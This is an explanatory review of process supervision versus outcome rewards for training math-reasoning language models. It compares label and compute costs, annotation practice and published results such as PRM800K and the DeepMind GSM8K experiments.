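# What process supervision costs compared with outcome rewards, and whether it is worth it

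## What is being compared, and which costs count?

Process supervision and outcome supervision are two ways of training a language model that solves problems in written steps. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, such as whether the answer to a maths problem matches the reference answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each intermediate step. Step feedback is more informative because it shows where the mistake is, but someone or something has to read the steps, whereas a program can check many final answers at almost no cost. Researchers have argued since 2022 over whether the extra information is worth the expense, partly because they count different costs.

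Most of the evidence comes from math problems, and much of the vocabulary goes back to two papers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, made the same comparison on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

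### One solution, two kinds of label

Take the problem: if 2x + 3 = 13, what is |x| (the size of x, ignoring its sign)? Suppose a model writes:

1. 2x = 10
2. so x = −5
3. so |x| = 5

The final answer is right, but step 2 is wrong because x is 5. The absolute value in the question hides the error. An outcome label applies to the whole solution, which here is "correct", so training on it encourages step 2 as much as step 1. With step labels, each step gets its own label, so step 1 is correct and step 2 is incorrect. The treatment of step 3 depends on the convention. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake and counted every step from there on as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first mistake, so step 3 would get no label under their rule.

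Outcome labels and step labels give the same information about a flawless solution. When the final answer is wrong, both show that the solution contains a mistake, and step labels also show where it is. The two contradict each other only when a solution reaches the right answer despite a faulty step.

Such cases are common enough that *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into six types. Its illustrations include the sign slip and a solver who cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. In a real example from the DeepMind experiments, a model was asked how many masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. It correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

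A step label can measure either correctness or value. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines correctness as whether the steps so far are sound, and value as the chance that the solution will reach the right answer. A person checking step 2 for correctness would mark it wrong. Monte Carlo labelling, in which a machine samples continuations from a step and counts how many reach the right answer, would probably pass it, since nearly every continuation from x = −5 ends at 5. A developer who pays for Monte Carlo labels could therefore still miss the mistake.

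### Who writes, who scores

The policy is the model in training, the one that writes the solutions. A rollout is one solution sampled from the policy, or one continuation of a partial solution. Something then has to score the rollouts, and there are three main candidates:

- A verifiable reward comes from a program, such as an answer match or a unit test, with no learned judge.
- An outcome reward model (ORM) is a model trained on outcome labels to predict whether a whole solution is correct. Unlike the program, it needs no answer key when it scores a new problem.
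- A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities to get one score per solution, so a PRM that gave the three steps above 0.98, 0.05 and 0.90 would score the whole at about 0.04.

A reward model can be used to train a policy or to select among its outputs. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N solutions to a problem and the user keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. Lightman and colleagues studied only best-of-N selection, though people cite their results in arguments about training.

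The other use is reinforcement learning. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop in which the policy generates rollouts, an assessor scores them, and an update shifts the policy towards the better ones. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several rollouts of the same problem and favours those that score above the group's average. When every rollout in the group gets the same outcome reward, the policy learns nothing from that reward, but step scores could still distinguish between the rollouts.

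The two uses also incur scoring costs at different times. Best-of-N needs the scorer for every question a user asks, while reinforcement learning needs it only during training, and the finished policy can run without it.

### Five costs

For reinforcement learning the relevant costs are these, with a program-checked answer on one side and a learned PRM on the other.

| Cost | Program-checked answers | PRM | When it falls due |
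|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | One reference answer per problem | Judgements on the steps of many solutions | Once |
| Compute to generate labels | None | Sampled continuations or a judge model, if machines do the labelling | Once |
| Reward-model training | None | A training run | Once per version of the PRM |
| Verifier inference during policy training | Close to zero | A model reads every rollout | Every training step |
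| Policy rollouts | The full number | The full number, or fewer if the policy learns faster | Every training step |

An outcome reward model (ORM) falls between process supervision and plain outcome rewards. Its labels can come free from the answer key, but it requires training and inference. Both methods also require updating the policy at every training step, and any compute total has to include that.

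The labels in the label row differ in how far they can be reused. A reference answer can grade any number of rollouts on the same problem, whereas a step label applies directly to only one written solution. Developers who buy step labels therefore nearly always train a PRM on them, so that the model can generalise to rollouts no annotator has seen. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the sources of step labels into people, machines and mixtures of the two. People give the most faithful labels, but machines can produce the most. Machine labelling replaces part of the spending on annotators with spending on compute, and Monte Carlo labelling in particular can take a great deal of compute.

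The one-off costs of a reward model can recur. As the policy changes, its solutions become less like those the reward model learned from, and Pan and colleagues point out that the reward model must then extrapolate. One remedy is to retrain it, perhaps on fresh labels, which repeats those costs. Uesato and colleagues retrained the reward model after every round of reinforcement learning in one set-up, but kept it fixed in another because retraining had made no significant difference in early trials.

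Verifier inference is the hardest cost to state in general because it depends on the kind of verifier. A PRM that only outputs scores can grade every step in a single pass over the finished solution. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a score, which can take as long as solving the problem. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the stronger judge models accurate but too slow to use inside reinforcement learning, and trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier instead. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides the compute of a training run into rollouts, policy updates and reward evaluation. Reward evaluation uses negligible compute when a rule computes the reward, but a substantial amount when a PRM does. The paper counts compute only from the start of policy training, so it leaves out labels and the training of the PRM.

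A developer who chooses process supervision pays a fixed cost up front and an extra cost on every rollout, hoping to recover both by needing fewer rollouts. Over a long training run, the fixed cost becomes a smaller share of the total, but the extra cost keeps growing with the number of rollouts.

### Matched on what?

A fair comparison gives both methods the same budget, but that budget can be measured in number of solutions, number of judgements, annotator hours, FLOPs (floating-point operations, the usual unit of compute) or elapsed time. Which method performs better can depend on the measure chosen.

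In an invented example, two teams train the same policy to the same test score. The outcome team needs 80,000 rollouts. The process team needs 30,000, each with eight steps, and scores them with a large PRM. One unit of compute is the amount needed to generate a rollout and update the policy on it. Scoring a rollout with the PRM takes two more units, and training the PRM beforehand took 5,000. Generating 1,000 rollouts and updating the policy on them takes 30 minutes. Scoring them adds 10 minutes, because the PRM processes a finished text in parallel, while the policy has to generate it one word at a time.

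| Resource | Outcome team | Process team | Who needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 80,000 | 30,000 | Process |
| Judgements during training | 80,000 | 240,000 | Outcome |
| Annotator hours | 10 | 500 | Outcome |
| Units of compute | 80,000 | 95,000 | Outcome |
| Hours of policy training | 40 | 20 | Process |

Every row describes the same pair of runs, and the verdicts are easily reversed. With a smaller PRM that uses one unit of compute per rollout, the process team's total compute falls to 65,000 units and it comes out ahead on compute. If time is counted from the start of annotation, ten annotators working in parallel add 50 hours, and the process team falls behind on time.

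The gap between FLOPs and elapsed time in the invented example also occurs in practice. Besta and colleagues identify the policy's word-by-word generation as the bottleneck in elapsed time, while a reward model that outputs only a score runs efficiently in parallel. A generative verifier loses that advantage because it also generates text word by word.

Counting compute instead of solutions reversed the result of one published comparison, though it was about selecting answers, not process versus outcome labels. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared a generative verifier with majority voting, which samples many solutions and takes the most common answer. The verifier matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But it checked each solution 32 times, and each check could be twice as long as a solution, so by the paper's formula one checked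 solution took as much compute as 65 unchecked ones. Measured in FLOPs, the verifier needed up to 8 times the compute to match majority voting, and 128 times the compute to beat it by 3.8%.

The same question applies to some recent results in favour of process rewards. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports that a policy trained with step scores on 4 rollouts per problem reached 74.1% on a 500-problem MATH test, against 69.7% for outcome-only training on 16. That is a large saving in rollouts, but the policy had 1.5 billion parameters and the PRM that read each of its rollouts had 7 billion. The paper states that it does not fully count PRM inference and does not claim a saving in total compute.

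Without an answer key, an annotator checking whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway. Partly for this reason, Lightman and colleagues chose to label steps only up to the first mistake, which keeps the human effort similar for an outcome label and a set of step labels. Outcome labels save annotator time only where the answer is easy to check.

### Right answers and right reasons

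Process supervision and outcome rewards may improve different things, although the comparison so far assumes that they don't. Final-answer error is the share of problems that the model answers wrongly. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains a mistake. The |x| solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, so it counts only toward trace error.

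A training method can save labelling and still get nearly as many final answers right, but its reasoning may be worse, which would matter to a maths tutor. In the 2022 GSM8K experiments, a policy trained only on final answers used one to four tokens (word fragments) of labelling per question, while one trained to imitate human-written solutions used hundreds. Their final-answer error rates were close, at 23.5% and 22.3%, but the trace error rate, which measures faulty reasoning, was 19.8% for the first policy and 11.4% for the second.

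More training on answers does not obviously close that gap. Ding and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter policy through outcome-only reinforcement learning and found that about 30% of its correct rollouts contained flawed reasoning, a share that barely changed as accuracy rose. Mang and colleagues tested leading 2025 models on 32 problems and found unsound reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. They chose problems that a small model had never solved with valid reasoning, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems. But they do show that stronger models still sometimes reached correct answers through unsound reasoning.

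Trace error is also expensive to measure. Final-answer error takes only a string match, but to measure trace error, Uesato and colleagues had people read the solutions to 200 correctly answered problems per model, with more than one annotator on each. The annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% above would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. Ding and colleagues used a language model as judge, which is cheaper, but they found that many such judges flag trivial issues like an unsimplified fraction. Trace-error figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

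The choice of measure can change how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget. Wilhelm and Kao trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with a PRM at roughly equal total compute and varied the share that went to policy updates. The run with the most updates had the best final-answer accuracy, but a separate judge of reasoning quality scored a run with fewer updates higher, at 0.761 versus 0.746. That difference could easily be noise because it is small and the experiment used few random seeds.

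## What does a human step label cost compared with an automatically checked answer?

The gap in human work between step labels and automatic answer checks grows with every solution a developer samples. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) compares the work required for N questions, with n sampled solutions per question and an average of m steps per solution. People must make N × n × m judgements to label every step, or N × n to judge each solution as a whole. If a program can compare final answers with a key, people supply only N reference answers, one per question, however many solutions the model writes.

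In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. The paper's dataset of 900 such puzzles, with 100 solutions each, has 360,914 step labels and 90,000 outcome labels. That is about four step labels per outcome label, because solutions average about four steps. For GSM8K, the paper compares 2,619,923 step judgements with 7,473 reference answers, a ratio of about 350 to 1.

The factor of 350 comes mostly from sampling 100 solutions per question. With three per question, the number Uesato and colleagues labelled, the same formula gives a factor between 11 and 12. GPT-4 labelled the GSM8K steps and hand-written rules labelled the puzzles, so nobody paid people to make 2.6 million judgements. The factor of four is also hypothetical, because a program can check whether an expression equals 24 and nobody needs to judge those solutions by hand.

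Reference answers also take work. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, had to recruit people who were good at maths to write GSM8K's problems and worked solutions. But they did that work once, and later projects can train on GSM8K's answers for free.

### One reading, several labels

Human annotators don't usually label each step separately, although the O(Nnm) count treats each step label as a separate piece of work. In the 2022 DeepMind experiments, annotators were given the reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo before reaching the right solution. All the step labels for a solution followed from that one mark. The final training set had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, or about six per solution. Longer solutions still take longer to read, but the number of human decisions grew with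 the number of solutions, much as it would for hand-made outcome labels.

Much of the effort went into finding capable annotators. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates on four solutions for which three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake. Candidates had to get at least three right, and 21 entered the pool. The researchers then gave 20% of the training problems to more than one annotator and dropped anyone whose agreement with the others fell below 75%. This removed four of the 21 annotators and 21% of the labelled data, cutting the set from 675 problems to 530.

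To get more from its budget, the team labelled three solutions per problem, and only for problems that the model's majority vote had got wrong. They also tried asking annotators to rewrite the faulty step correctly, but the task was hard to explain precisely, and agreement was harder to measure for rewritten steps than for marked ones.

On the training problems that more than one person had labelled, annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.915. Both figures are slightly inflated because the researchers had used the same problems to decide which annotators to drop. For evaluation, annotators read solutions that had reached the right answer and judged whether the whole reasoning was correct. They agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34, which implies that raters giving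 the same mix of verdicts at random would have agreed about 80% of the time. The kappas are not strictly comparable because the tasks differ, but the paper's explanation for the gap is plausible: a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a clear-cut mistake, while a faulty step on the way to a right answer is easier to miss or excuse.

The annotators were least reliable in the one case where step labels contradict the answer check, which is a problem for anyone buying step labels. Using more raters per solution would help, but the cost would rise in proportion. Evaluation already took more solutions than training, with 2,000 used to measure trace error for ten models and 1,560 in the whole training set.

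### How OpenAI collected a million labels

PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, is about a hundred times larger. Labellers produced 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions to MATH problems, or 10.7 per solution. The researchers used about 800,000 of these labels, on 75,000 solutions, for training. They discarded the remaining labels, roughly 26%, which came from quality-control questions and from tasks that the labeller could not complete.

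Labellers rated each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct and reasonable but made no progress towards the solution. Labellers could see the correct final answer, which sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings, but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method.

In the first phase of collection, labellers rated several alternative next steps at each point in a solution, and could write their own if all of them were bad. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen good step. Many of the alternatives were repetitive, and some solutions went through many sensible steps without making progress, so labellers spent a lot of time on steps of little interest. This phase produced about 40,000 labels, 5% of the dataset.

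In the second phase, a model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first negative step. Before this phase, every labeller answered 30 screening questions, for which researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably be called incorrect. Only labellers who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. Each later round of collection included another 10 to 20 hidden test problems, which the researchers used to remove labellers whose quality had slipped too far and to write teaching material on common mistakes.

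Even a dataset this large is of limited use to other developers, because its labels are for solutions written by one OpenAI model. *StepWiser* (2025) notes that most human step labels cover the output of proprietary models that outside researchers cannot access, and it uses machine estimates instead.

### Choosing which solutions to label

A human label adds little when a solution contains an obvious error that the current PRM already scores low. Lightman and colleagues therefore used active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that people label. They sampled many solutions per problem, checked the final answers automatically, ranked the solutions with wrong answers by the score of their best PRM so far, and showed labellers the highest-ranked ones. A high score on a solution with a wrong answer means that the PRM has scored at least one incorrect step too high, and the labeller's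 job is to find that step.

The researchers estimate that this kind of selection makes labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. Testing the claim with people would have meant paying for several versions of the dataset, so they ran a simulation in which their largest PRM played the part of the labellers:

1. They trained a small selector PRM on one solution per problem.
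2. The selector scored 1,000 solutions to each problem.
3. For each training set, 80% of the solutions were the most convincing wrong answers, and the other 20% were the most convincing of whatever remained, right or wrong.
4. The large PRM labelled these solutions, and a new small PRM trained on its labels.

The researchers then fitted one line to performance against dataset size with active learning and another without it, and got the 2.6 from the two slopes. The largest actively chosen dataset, with 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below its line. Their best explanation is that choosing 200 solutions from a pool of 1,000 doesn't allow them to be selective enough.

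The 2.6 figure is a saving in labels supplied by a model. A person may well take longer to find a convincing mistake than an obvious one, in which case the saving in hours would be smaller. The simulation can't measure this, because the large PRM scores easy and hard solutions with the same effort. Generating and scoring 1,000 solutions per problem also takes compute, and labellers would never read most of those solutions.

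During the real label collection, the researchers retrained their PRM between each of ten rounds to keep finding new weak spots. When they tried retraining the selector in the simulation, the process was unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting models were no better than those trained without retraining. They still expect some form of retraining to help, but say they have no concrete evidence for this.

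Active learning also changes which solutions get labelled. In the first phase, 85.1% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer, but in the second only 13.2% did. Most of the money therefore went on finding mistakes in solutions that a program had already marked as wrong, and relatively little on correct answers with bad reasoning. This is a sensible way to train a PRM to spot errors, but less clearly a good way to reduce trace error, which concerns only solutions with correct answers.

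The method also needs an answer checker. Without one, a developer could still show people the solutions that the PRM rates highest, but would not know which contained a mistake. The demonstrated saving therefore applies to problems where outcome labels are nearly free, and may not carry over to problems where they are expensive.

### When no program can check the answer

When an answer can't be checked easily, Lightman and colleagues expect step and outcome labels to take a person about the same amount of work, since the annotator has to look for the first mistake either way. Some later annotation projects fit this. *OSReward* (2026) tests reward models that judge computer-use agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. Its annotators gave each attempt at a task a single outcome label, but to decide on it they replayed the attempt step by step and wrote down their reasons.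 Three people judged each attempt, and the annotation and review took roughly 800 hours. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) likewise asked experts for a single yes or no on each maths solution, but told them to take the intermediate reasoning into account. In both projects, the annotators did much of the reading that step labels require.

However, the argument depends on stopping at the first mistake. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label every step of 200 solutions, most of them to open-ended olympiad problems. A step counted as incorrect if it contained a mistake or followed from an earlier one, so annotators had to keep tracing the logic after the first mistake. Of the 1,860 steps, 780 were incorrect. The annotators could have skipped some of this work if they had only needed to judge whether each solution was correct.

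Annotators may also agree that a solution is wrong but disagree about where. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark in logic and science, had three annotators mark the first wrong step and the type of error in each solution, and discarded the roughly 15% of solutions without a majority view. Three people answering yes or no always produce a majority, so plain verdicts would have lost almost no solutions to disagreement. Losing 15% makes each usable solution about 18% more expensive, a real increase but a small one beside the factor of 350. Other datasets may not have this extra cost, since the GSM8K annotators agreed well on the location of the first mistake when the answer was wrong.

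A bigger exception is work whose result people can judge without following the steps. If a solver reports a probability of 1.4, the annotator can reject the solution without reading the steps. Uesato and colleagues mention chip design, where people can measure the finished layout's area and power consumption, but judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. They also cite earlier work on summarising books, where step labels were the cheaper option. Human approval of full-book summaries would have been prohibitively expensive, but people could supervise the smaller summaries from which a model built up the full one.

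The equal-cost argument holds for proofs and long derivations, because a proof is correct only if each of its steps is, but it shouldn't be extended to every task that lacks an automatic checker. Even where judging a whole solution costs the same as labelling its steps, both may be expensive. The MATH labellers had the final answer, and annotators in both the DeepMind and the olympiad projects had a full reference solution. Without these, both kinds of labelling would cost more.

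### Hours and wages

Pay is the least documented part of the cost of step labels. Uesato and colleagues say that researchers must pay annotators at least a local living wage, but give no rate. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected expert error labels in fields including medicine and coding, and they describe such labels as expensive and time-consuming to produce. They say this is why most research on overseeing AI systems has tested only whether a judge reaches the right verdict on a solution, not whether the judge has found the real mistake.

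Published wages for expert annotation other than step labeling vary widely. *MRMR* (2025), a test of document retrieval in academic subjects, paid a base rate of $7 an hour. Each question took 10 minutes of work, plus 4 minutes for a second person to validate it. *Multimodal RewardBench* paid its experts $250 an hour.

Labelling time is better documented. Pandit and colleagues report over 500 hours of labour for their 1,860 step labels, including three rounds of review. That is about 16 minutes per step and two and a half hours per solution. PRM800K's released records include the time spent on each solution, and a sample record shows 278 seconds for one that failed at its third step. One record can't establish an average, but it suggests that labelling took minutes per solution rather than hours.

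None of these projects reports both the pay and the time for step labels in maths, so any price depends on assumptions. The table assumes a wage of $40 an hour throughout. For PRM800K, it also assumes five minutes for each of the 101,599 solutions and divides the total cost by the 800,000 labels that the researchers kept. The first row covers the 12,000 problems behind PRM800K and assumes that someone wrote each reference answer from scratch in ten minutes.

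| What people produce | Hours | Cost at $40 an hour | Cost per usable step label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers to 12,000 problems | 2,000 (assumed) | $80,000 | Not applicable |
| PRM800K step labels | 8,470 (assumed) | $339,000 | $0.42 |
| Hard2Verify step labels | 500 (reported) | $20,000 | $10.75 |

On these assumptions, the PRM800K labels cost about four times as much as a fresh set of reference answers. The cost ratio is much smaller than the ratio of label counts because writing an answer takes longer than judging a step. The MATH answers already existed, so only the step labels cost money. The active learning method also needed those answers, so a developer without them would have to pay for both the answers and the step labels.

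If the 2.6-fold gain held for human labellers, random selection would have needed about $880,000 of labels to get the same result, so active learning would have saved more than half a million dollars. Even at a much lower wage, the saving would justify a lot of extra sampling.

A Hard2Verify label would cost between about $2 at MRMR's base rate of $7 an hour and $67 at the rate Multimodal RewardBench paid, though few people who can grade an olympiad proof are likely to accept the lower rate. Because Hard2Verify is a benchmark with several rounds of review, these figures probably overstate what a training label needs to cost. But its solutions came from leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of its annotators had an advanced graduate education in mathematics. In 2022, DeepMind's annotators only had to follow grade-school arithmetic reliably, and most candidates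 still failed the test. As models take on harder problems, fewer people can label their steps and each solution takes longer to read, while checking a numerical answer against a key remains almost free.

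## Do step labels beat answer labels when the data are matched?

The two best-known comparisons of step labels and outcome labels seem to contradict each other, but neither study's main results come from matched data. On GSM8K in 2022, Uesato and colleagues got nearly the same final-answer error from both kinds of label. On MATH in 2023, Lightman and colleagues got clearly better results from step labels. Lightman and colleagues also ran a matched experiment, using a model instead of human labellers.

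### GSM8K in 2022

The DeepMind researchers started from a 70-billion-parameter language model and used 7,118 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. They trained one kind of policy to imitate the worked solutions that come with GSM8K, which they count as process supervision because the policy learns from every written step. They gave the other kind only five worked solutions, in its prompt, and then trained it on feedback about its own attempts.

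At test time, each policy generated 96 solutions per problem. The researchers then chose either the most common answer or, if they had a reward model, the answer whose solutions had the highest total score.

| What the policy learned from | How the answer was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
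| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Worked solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Worked solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The fairest test of the reward models uses the policy trained only on worked solutions, because only the reward model changes. Final-answer error was 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. That is a difference of about nine problems out of 1,319, and chance could easily move either figure by a point. Trace error was 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM, a difference of about two of the 200 solutions that annotators read for each model.

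Results on the paper's other tests were also close. When the system could decline 30% of the problems, selection with either reward model cut the error on the rest to about a fifth. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, all the models got 60% to 70% wrong, with no visible pattern by type of supervision. One of the larger differences was in favour of the ORM. When a policy gave a single answer without voting, its error was 31.2% after training on ORM scores and 34.4% after training on PRM scores.

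Systems with a PRM had much lower trace error, but human step labels explain little of the gap. Their trace error was 3.5% to 3.8%, against 12.4% for the best policy trained directly on final answers without worked solutions to imitate. A policy trained to imitate worked solutions reached 4.4% with an ORM, and the policy trained on ORM scores reached 5.5% with no step labels and no worked solutions beyond the five in its prompt. Uesato and colleagues think this is because the ORM had learned to recognise sound steps.

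The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. The researchers had only 1,560 annotated solutions, too few to train a PRM from scratch, so they started its training from the finished ORM. That ORM had been trained on 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems, which gave it 683,328 free outcome labels, or about 69 for each of the PRM's 9,856 human step labels. The PRM's 14.1% therefore reflects both kinds of supervision, and the step labels contributed at most 0.7 points. We don't know how well a PRM trained on the step labels alone would have done.

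### MATH in 2023

Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their large reward models from the base version of GPT-4. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the solution the PRM scored highest was correct for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. The PRM beat both no matter how many solutions were compared, and its lead grew as that number rose.

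The training sets behind this result were very different. The ORM learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, in total an order of magnitude more than the PRM's 75,000. The PRM's solutions were chosen by active learning, so most of them were convincing wrong answers. Training the ORM on those same solutions would have badly skewed its estimate of how often the policy is right, and mixing them with random samples did not improve the ORM. The ORM's labels also came from answer checks, which pass solutions like the |x| one.

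So the ORM had more data, but the PRM's data were better chosen and more carefully graded. The researchers say these models are not ideal for a direct comparison. The PRM also beat the ORM outside MATH. On recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition maths, the PRM's choice from 100 solutions per question was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. The ORM did worse than majority voting on the advanced-placement exams in calculus, chemistry and physics, and came out ahead of it overall only because of the competition problems.

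OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes the result as a negative "alignment tax", at least in maths. An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer method. This measure covers only accuracy and leaves out the cost of buying 800,000 step labels to improve it.

### The same solutions with three kinds of label

To isolate the effect of the labels, Lightman and colleagues moved to small models, pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute than GPT-4. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small policy and labelled every dataset in three ways:

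- An answer check marked the whole solution right or wrong.
- The large PRM judged the whole solution, and passed it only if every step passed.
- The large PRM labelled each step, up to the first one it rejected.

The reward models were otherwise identical, with the same solutions and base model. A competent judge would fail the |x| solution under the second scheme and would also locate its mistake under the third.

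At every dataset size, the reward model trained on step labels was best at picking a correct solution from 500 candidates. The model trained on the judge's verdicts on whole solutions came second, and the one trained on answer checks came last. The advantage of step labels over answer checks therefore has two parts. The gap between answer checks and the judge's verdicts comes from solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which answer checks mark as correct. The remaining gap, between the judge's verdicts and its step labels, comes from knowing where the mistake is.

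Lightman and colleagues treat the judge's verdicts as the more relevant outcome baseline because they think MATH has more right answers reached through wrong reasoning than most domains. But for a developer deciding whether to pay for labels, the alternative is the answer check, because it costs nothing.

Using a PRM as the judge may also have made step labels look better than they are. A verdict on a whole solution depends on every step, so each step adds a chance of a false alarm. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of correct steps, it would fail about 18% of correct ten-step solutions. In a set of step labels, the same false alarm makes one label wrong and leaves the earlier ones intact. This can't fully explain the result, because step labels also beat the answer checks, which don't have this problem.

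### Does scale explain the disagreement?

Lightman and colleagues think their results differ from DeepMind's mainly because they had more step labels. They had 48 times as many step-labelled solutions. In their small-scale experiments, a little process supervision gave similar accuracy to a lot of outcome supervision, and they think DeepMind's result reflects that comparison.

The explanation is plausible, but the GSM8K experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looks. DeepMind's PRM was a heavily trained ORM with a few step labels added, so the near-tie doesn't show that a small set of step labels is worth as much as a large set of outcome labels. The result is consistent with 1,560 step-labeled solutions being too few to add much.

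Differences in problem difficulty could also explain the results. On hard problems most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so an ORM learns little from one more solution labelled wrong, whereas a step label still shows how far the solver got. Lightman and colleagues give this as a reason why process supervision works, and it implies that grade-school problems should benefit less. But they found that the PRM beat the ORM at every level of difficulty within MATH. On the easiest fifth of problems, the ORM got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it could rate above the correct ones. This somewhat favours the scale explanation, though only a large set of step labels on GSM8K would settle the question.

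### Reading the curves by cost

The small-scale curves plot accuracy against the number of solutions per problem. A developer with a budget needs to see accuracy plotted against cost, and on that plot there may no longer be a clear winner.

The money row in the table below uses the earlier assumptions for PRM800K ($40 an hour and five minutes per solution), which put each step-labelled solution at $3.33. If sampling a solution and checking its answer costs half a cent, one step-labelled solution would cost as much as about 670 answer-labelled solutions.

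| What both sides spend equally | Step-labelled solutions per problem | Outcome-labelled solutions per problem | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 10 | 10 | Step labels |
| Human readings, with no answer key | 10 | 10 | Step labels |
| Judgements, counting each step separately | 10 | About 107 | Unclear |
| Money, with free answer checks | 10 | About 6,700 | Untested |

If both kinds of label take a person the same amount of work, as assumed in the second row, we should compare the judge's step labels with its verdicts on the same solutions, and the step labels do better in that comparison.

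The third row uses PRM800K's average of 10.7 labels per solution. It is the kind of unequal comparison in which Lightman and colleagues say step labels and answer labels can perform equally well.

The fourth row is far outside the range the experiments tested. The largest small-scale dataset had 200 solutions per problem, and the large ORM had 100. With an equal budget, the large ORM could have had more than 5,000. Each additional attempt at the same problems would probably teach it less, and training on that many would take a lot of compute. A developer might do better to spend the money on new problems. The mixed dataset did not improve the ORM, which hints that more free data of the same sort would not have closed the gap, but this is thin evidence about an increase of more than fiftyfold. The 2023 results therefore establish that a step-labelled solution is worth more than an outcome-labelled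 one, but not whether it is worth several hundred of them.

### The same test in fourteen subjects

OpenAI said it was unknown how far its results would generalise beyond maths. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, using ORMs and PRMs built on the same base models. They also compared reward models that only output scores with generative verifiers.

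In maths they trained on PRM800K and derived the outcome labels from the human step labels, counting a solution as correct only if all its steps were. This is close to a human-labelled version of the OpenAI small-scale experiment, because both reward models learned from the same solutions and the same human labels. Among the score-only models, the PRM again did better than the ORM at choosing from 16 solutions per problem. The smaller ORM did worse than majority voting. However, Lightman and colleagues thought PRM800K was too skewed for an ORM, because only about 14% of its solutions reach the right answer, and this skew may have held the ORM back.

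The advantage of step labels disappeared among the generative verifiers, where the one trained on outcome labels slightly outperformed the one trained on step labels. Each was trained on about 35,000 critiques by a stronger model, QwQ-32B, that work through a solution and then give a verdict. The researchers kept only critiques whose verdicts matched the labels. A model that learns from such examples to check a solution step by step may benefit less from labels that mark where the mistakes are.

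The results changed further on a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, including law, health and engineering. The score-only ORM and PRM were about level, and the generative outcome verifier was the best overall. But a language model had labelled the steps, since expert labels in so many subjects would have been very expensive. When Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the score-only PRM was very sensitive to the errors. The tie may therefore have more to do with poor step labels than with whether good ones help. The two generative verifiers also had unequal amounts of data. After discarding critiques that disagreed with the labels, the researchers had 171,780 examples for the outcome verifier and 94,156 for the step verifier, and the discarded critiques were disproportionately about long solutions.

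Their other explanation is the length of the solutions. A PRM usually treats a solution as failed once it contains a wrong step, so every extra step is another chance to reject a good solution by mistake. It also penalises solvers that make an error and then correct it. In the maths test set, 15.3% of the solutions had a wrong step but a right answer, and PRMs were especially poor at predicting that those answers were right.

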